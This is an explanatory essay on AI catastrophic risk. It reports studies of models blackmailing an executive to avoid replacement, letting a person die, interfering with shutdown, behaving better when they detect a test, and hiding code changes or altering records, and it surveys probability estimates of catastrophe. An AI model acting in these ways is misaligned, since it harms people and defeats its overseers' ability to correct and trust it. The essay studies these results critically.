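In the best-known experiment on this subject, a person is the direct obstacle to a model's goal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company and has the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails show that the company is changing direction, that a new system will replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers discouraged milder responses, for example by stating that other decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds.

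Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals could be enough by itself to lead to blackmail. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. If the models meant it, this was an objective error, because they understood the situation and chose the harm as a means to their goal.

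In Thorstad's example, GPT-4o gave moral reasons for refusing to cause tumours, but it only had to answer a question. A model carrying out a task can act against its own stated view. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business simulation after describing price-fixing as unethical.

The blackmail scenario is very contrived. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, whom Willison quotes, said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. That doesn't make the results false, but it means the 96 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often models blackmail people at work. When the study came out, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

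Models may also have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the blackmail was closer to imitation than to a calculated plan. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers can train a model to play a better character, but a model with real email could still harm the victim. The police tip was also only an example, and it still reached a real website.

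### Did later models stop, or recognise the test?

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, which means that none resorted to blackmail in the test. Anthropic credits changes to its training.

According to Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results for blackmail and two similar scenarios because the model's output had often identified them as tests. Anthropic suspected that the model also detected this when its output didn't mention it, and did not trust its behaviour to be representative of a real emergency.

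Recognising a test can make a large difference to how a model behaves. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large makes a later model's perfect score hard to interpret, because the score could reflect better values or an ability to recognise the test.

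In a follow-up with more realistic scenarios, Anthropic describes newer models in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a change to some code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them. These case studies show that removing blackmail did not remove every related behaviour. They were meant to give developers something concrete to measure, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

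Tests can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything as bad as the PyPI incident, because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Its *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, and that in one case this happened in 97 per cent of runs. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 runs out of 100 despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9 runs out of 100 without that instruction and in none with it.

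The theory of instrumental goals predicts such behaviour, since a system can't finish its problems once it is off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they weren't told which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that the shutdown took priority, they stopped resisting.

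Palisade then tried its own clearer instructions. Resistance became less common, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes interfered with shutdown. Models also resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again. Ambiguity about the mathematics problems doesn't explain that increase, but it could still be role-play, since many stories about AI feature machines that try to avoid being shut down.

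A model that misunderstands which instruction comes first has made a capability error, which a clearer instruction fixes. Such errors seem to account for much of the resistance. Resistance that continues after a clear instruction is better evidence of an objective error, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of 97 per cent.

### How far do these results carry?

A superintelligence might differ from these models in how it is built and trained, as well as in ability. Developers are also correcting the faults they find, and the fall from 80 to 30 per cent in the hacking exercise suggests that correction can work. Extrapolating from today's models could therefore overstate or understate the danger from a much more capable system.

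Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise in its four incidents. This is evidence against the models secretly planning to take power. It is less reassuring about indifference, because the crop system that clears villages also has no goal beyond its task.

The models also showed some concern for people. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had reason to think the attack was unauthorised, and even Mythos 5 stopped once it could no longer doubt that its surroundings were real. Models with no concern for people would not have behaved this way. The evidence fits a concern that is too weak and too easily argued away. A more capable system with the same level of concern could do far more damage before the facts became undeniable to it.

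## How likely are these outcomes?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from a fraction of 1 per cent to near certainty. Nobody can calculate this chance from past cases, because there haven't been any. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), the usual name for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Some researchers split the question into steps and multiply their probabilities. Others state an overall judgement, and surveys and forecasting panels collect many of these.

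### Multiplying premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each of the six premises that Thorstad later criticised. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
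| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

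Changing one input can change the result a lot. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that a reader today might put the first premise close to 100 per cent, which raises the total to about 8 per cent. Doubling the third premise to 80 per cent, while keeping Carlsmith's other figures, gives about 10 per cent. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might put the third premise at 10 per cent and the fourth at 20 per cent, which lowers the total to 0.4 per cent.

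Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises works only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find that hard to imagine. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems' goals are hard to control, and an argument has four premises that all depend on this. If control is hard, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise therefore has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the four gives about 6 per cent. The correct answer is about 33 per cent, because the premises tend to be true together. Anyone who learned that three of them were true should be almost sure that control is hard, and so should give the fourth a nearly 90 per cent chance.

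The number of premises can also bias the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80 per cent can't get above 26 per cent with six premises, but could reach 51 per cent with three. Carlsmith discussed both problems and tried to reduce them by restating his argument with fewer premises and by asking for the chance that things go well.

He calls his figure a lower bound, because AI systems could disempower humanity even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he also thinks the figure might be too high, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it.

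### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive and then multiply the chances that each way fails. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also co-wrote the argument about the falling climber.) They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
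- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. That figure rises to 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance of working, and falls to 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. A pessimist who assumes 10 per cent thinks each failure is nine times as likely as an optimist who assumes 90 per cent does, so their final answers differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561.

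People can also have more faith in some ways of surviving than in others. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters gives technical plateau 10 per cent, cultural plateau 20, alignment 50 and oversight 40. The chance of destruction is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22.

If this forecaster raised the figure for alignment from 50 to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, the result would drop from 22 per cent to about 4.

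Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. If you think there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the plateaus saves us, you still have to believe there is more than a 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight would work if neither does, or the total risk won't be below 5 per cent. Giving every way of surviving a 90 per cent chance would reduce the risk to 0.01 per cent, but they think that is unreasonably confident. Even if it were justified, the 0.01 per cent would be unreliable because, like the tiny figures for collider safety, it is only as good as the argument behind it.

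These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. His estimate stops at 2070, whereas *AI Survival Stories* covers a few thousand years. It counts extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the loss of political control alone.

Dung objected that the list of ways to survive is incomplete, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. For example, if there were many superintelligent systems, those that share human values might restrain the rest. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are willing to add it as a fifth way. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success, the estimate would fall from 6.25 per cent to about 3. But they doubt that they have missed much. If you list the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, such as illness or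 a cancelled babysitter, and they don't come, the reason will probably be on your list.

An estimate can also leave out ways of failing. A forecaster who estimates the chance of alignment will normally think about an AI's goals, but a system with excellent goals could still release the wrong crop microbe. If each way of surviving has a 50 per cent chance, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that powerful AI arrives and has good goals. If such a system had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity by mistake, the total risk would rise from 6.25 to 7.5 per cent, and the supposed upper bound would be too low.

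Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that multiplying the same set of factors for every kind of danger hides differences in how those dangers arise. They separately estimate the risk from a sudden catastrophe and the risk that people gradually lose control without one, then add the two.

### What individual experts say

Experts' figures refer to different events, periods and conditions, so an average of them would be meaningless.

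Yudkowsky and Soares are the most pessimistic. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). This claim is conditional and gives no date. Kraus also reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports this alongside Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent for extinction and Amodei's of 25 per cent that things go "really, really badly", but gives no time span for those two. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticises such numbers for having no data behind them, but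 misstates Hubinger's time span as "by 2030" after quoting it as "within the next decade".

Some researchers give higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

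Christiano's recent figures are for AI takeover, which people might survive. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his November 2026 lecture in Toronto, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He said anyone who then tried to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as one person against the US military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the three-year chance near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps.

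In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about a shorter period. Christiano said the risk of takeover over the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these full-speed figures imply that, if superintelligence did arrive within the year, the chance of takeover in that year would be more than 30 per cent.

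### Surveys and forecasting panels

Groups of experts tend to give lower figures than the individuals whose estimates make headlines. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those of an audience at a Harvard talk about AI. The audience averaged 50.5 per cent before the talk began, probably in part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend.

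The Forecasting Research Institute has run several panels that include "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Rose Hadshar and the institute describe its 2022 tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters debated the risks and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the newest panel, which answered in May and June 2026. In that panel's "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

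| Group | Event caused by AI, by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Death of over 10% of people | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of people | 2.13% |
| Worried experts in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Sceptics in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
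| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. It finds that the superforecasters did about as well as the other group on 38 questions, so their record gives little reason to trust them more. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, which matters because the 2026 panel thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The record is weak evidence about which group is right about 2100, because skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting the end of civilisation.

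*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The models learned from text that includes the human debate, so their answers aren't independent of it and may largely repeat it.

### How much of the risk comes from mistakes?

None of these estimates separates capability errors from objective errors. Carlsmith counts only power-seeking caused by a faulty objective, so his 5 per cent excludes a system with a good objective that ruins the world's crops by mistake. The question in the 2023 survey covered AI advances in general, including their deliberate misuse. The 241 language models had to choose the most likely main cause from loss of control, competitive pressures, organisational failures and malicious use. A wrong prediction by a superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into any of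 these categories.

The word "accident" can refer to different kinds of error. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano telling his Toronto audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". His lecture was about takeover, so he probably meant systems with the wrong goals rather than, say, a failed experiment.

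The 2026 panel came closest to breaking down the risk by cause, but only for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Many of the infrastructure errors would presumably be capability errors. But a disaster that kills a billion people may have different causes.

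Objective errors probably account for most of the risk of extinction. Carlsmith points out that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a system with the wrong goals may work against everyone who tries to stop it. A system that has made a capability error would usually try to limit the damage. If the crop microbe starts killing wheat, the system that released it has good reason to look for a cure, and some people would probably survive the famine.

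Capability errors may account for a larger share of disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Forecasters seem to think most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability for extinction was a quarter of their median for the death of more than 10 per cent of people, and for superforecasters the ratio was less than a fifth.

A combined figure can hide how much a remedy would help. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent, and better methods of giving AI the right goals would remove nine-tenths of the risk from objective errors. The total would fall to 1.9 per cent if objective errors make up 9 of the 10 points, but only to 5.5 per cent if they make up 5. Objective errors could also become a larger share of the risk as AI improves.

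Some catastrophes would involve both a mistake and indifference to people. For example, an AI that cares about people might make a mistake in training its successor that leaves the successor indifferent to them. Adding separate estimates of the two risks would count such cases twice.

### Why forecasters disagree

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's finding that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and give low estimates of the risk, and those who see it as an agent that people can't control and give high ones. Field also found that part of the disagreement comes from how familiar experts are with the main ideas in AI safety. Familiarity can't explain all of it, because Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith know the arguments very well and still give very different estimates.

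Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligent AI to building space probes, whose faults often show up only after launch, and to computer security, where an intelligent attacker looks for every gap. Kraus replies that analogies can also make the problem look easier. He writes that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while superintelligence has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also thinks AI could help solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus doubts that anyone can rule out an AI that is both useful and safe enough to trust.

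People can worry about this without being as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving each other. In Carlsmith's calculation, raising the probability that alignment is much harder from 40 to 100 per cent raises the total probability of catastrophe from 5 to about 13 per cent. The remaining difference from Yudkowsky's estimate has to come from the other premises.

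**Will early failures give people a second chance?** Carlsmith gave only 65 per cent to the premise that AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expected a good number of warnings first. People have sometimes held back from a technology, as with nuclear power after accidents and human cloning for ethical reasons. But companies under competitive pressure may patch each fault without solving the underlying problem, and a system might behave well until it was likely to succeed in resisting human control.

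Yudkowsky and Soares think people will learn little from success with weaker systems about the first system that could kill everyone, just as tests on Earth can't show that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus sees no good reason to expect such a sharp difference between that system and earlier ones. If capabilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. It is reasonable to hope this will work for objective errors that appear in weaker systems, but it offers less protection from a capability error that happens only when a system first acts on a global scale.

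Warnings also help only if people act on them. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others didn't. The median expert saw a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, although both had already been released. Gibbs reports that Christiano said in November that the past few months had brought roughly the signs he would expect shortly before something really bad happened. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

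**Could one system gain decisive power?** Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. Better security could stop a system from stealing a copy of itself or getting into a biology laboratory. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then that could oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to work together and leave people out.

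Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to compare one superintelligence with many. Suppose each system has a 50 per cent chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has the same chance of survival. If there are many, about half will share human values, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, people survive and the friendly half ends up with about half of the resources. This advantage disappears if the systems fight, or if the hostile ones can easily kill everyone before the friendly ones can stop them. Friendly systems might also be weaker, since making a system safe could reduce its abilities.

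The model leaves out capability errors, which could make many systems more dangerous than one. If ten superintelligences can each release organisms worldwide, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a ruinous mistake, the chance that at least one of them will is nearly 10 per cent. They could reduce that risk by checking each other's plans, but only if each was willing to wait for the others to finish checking.
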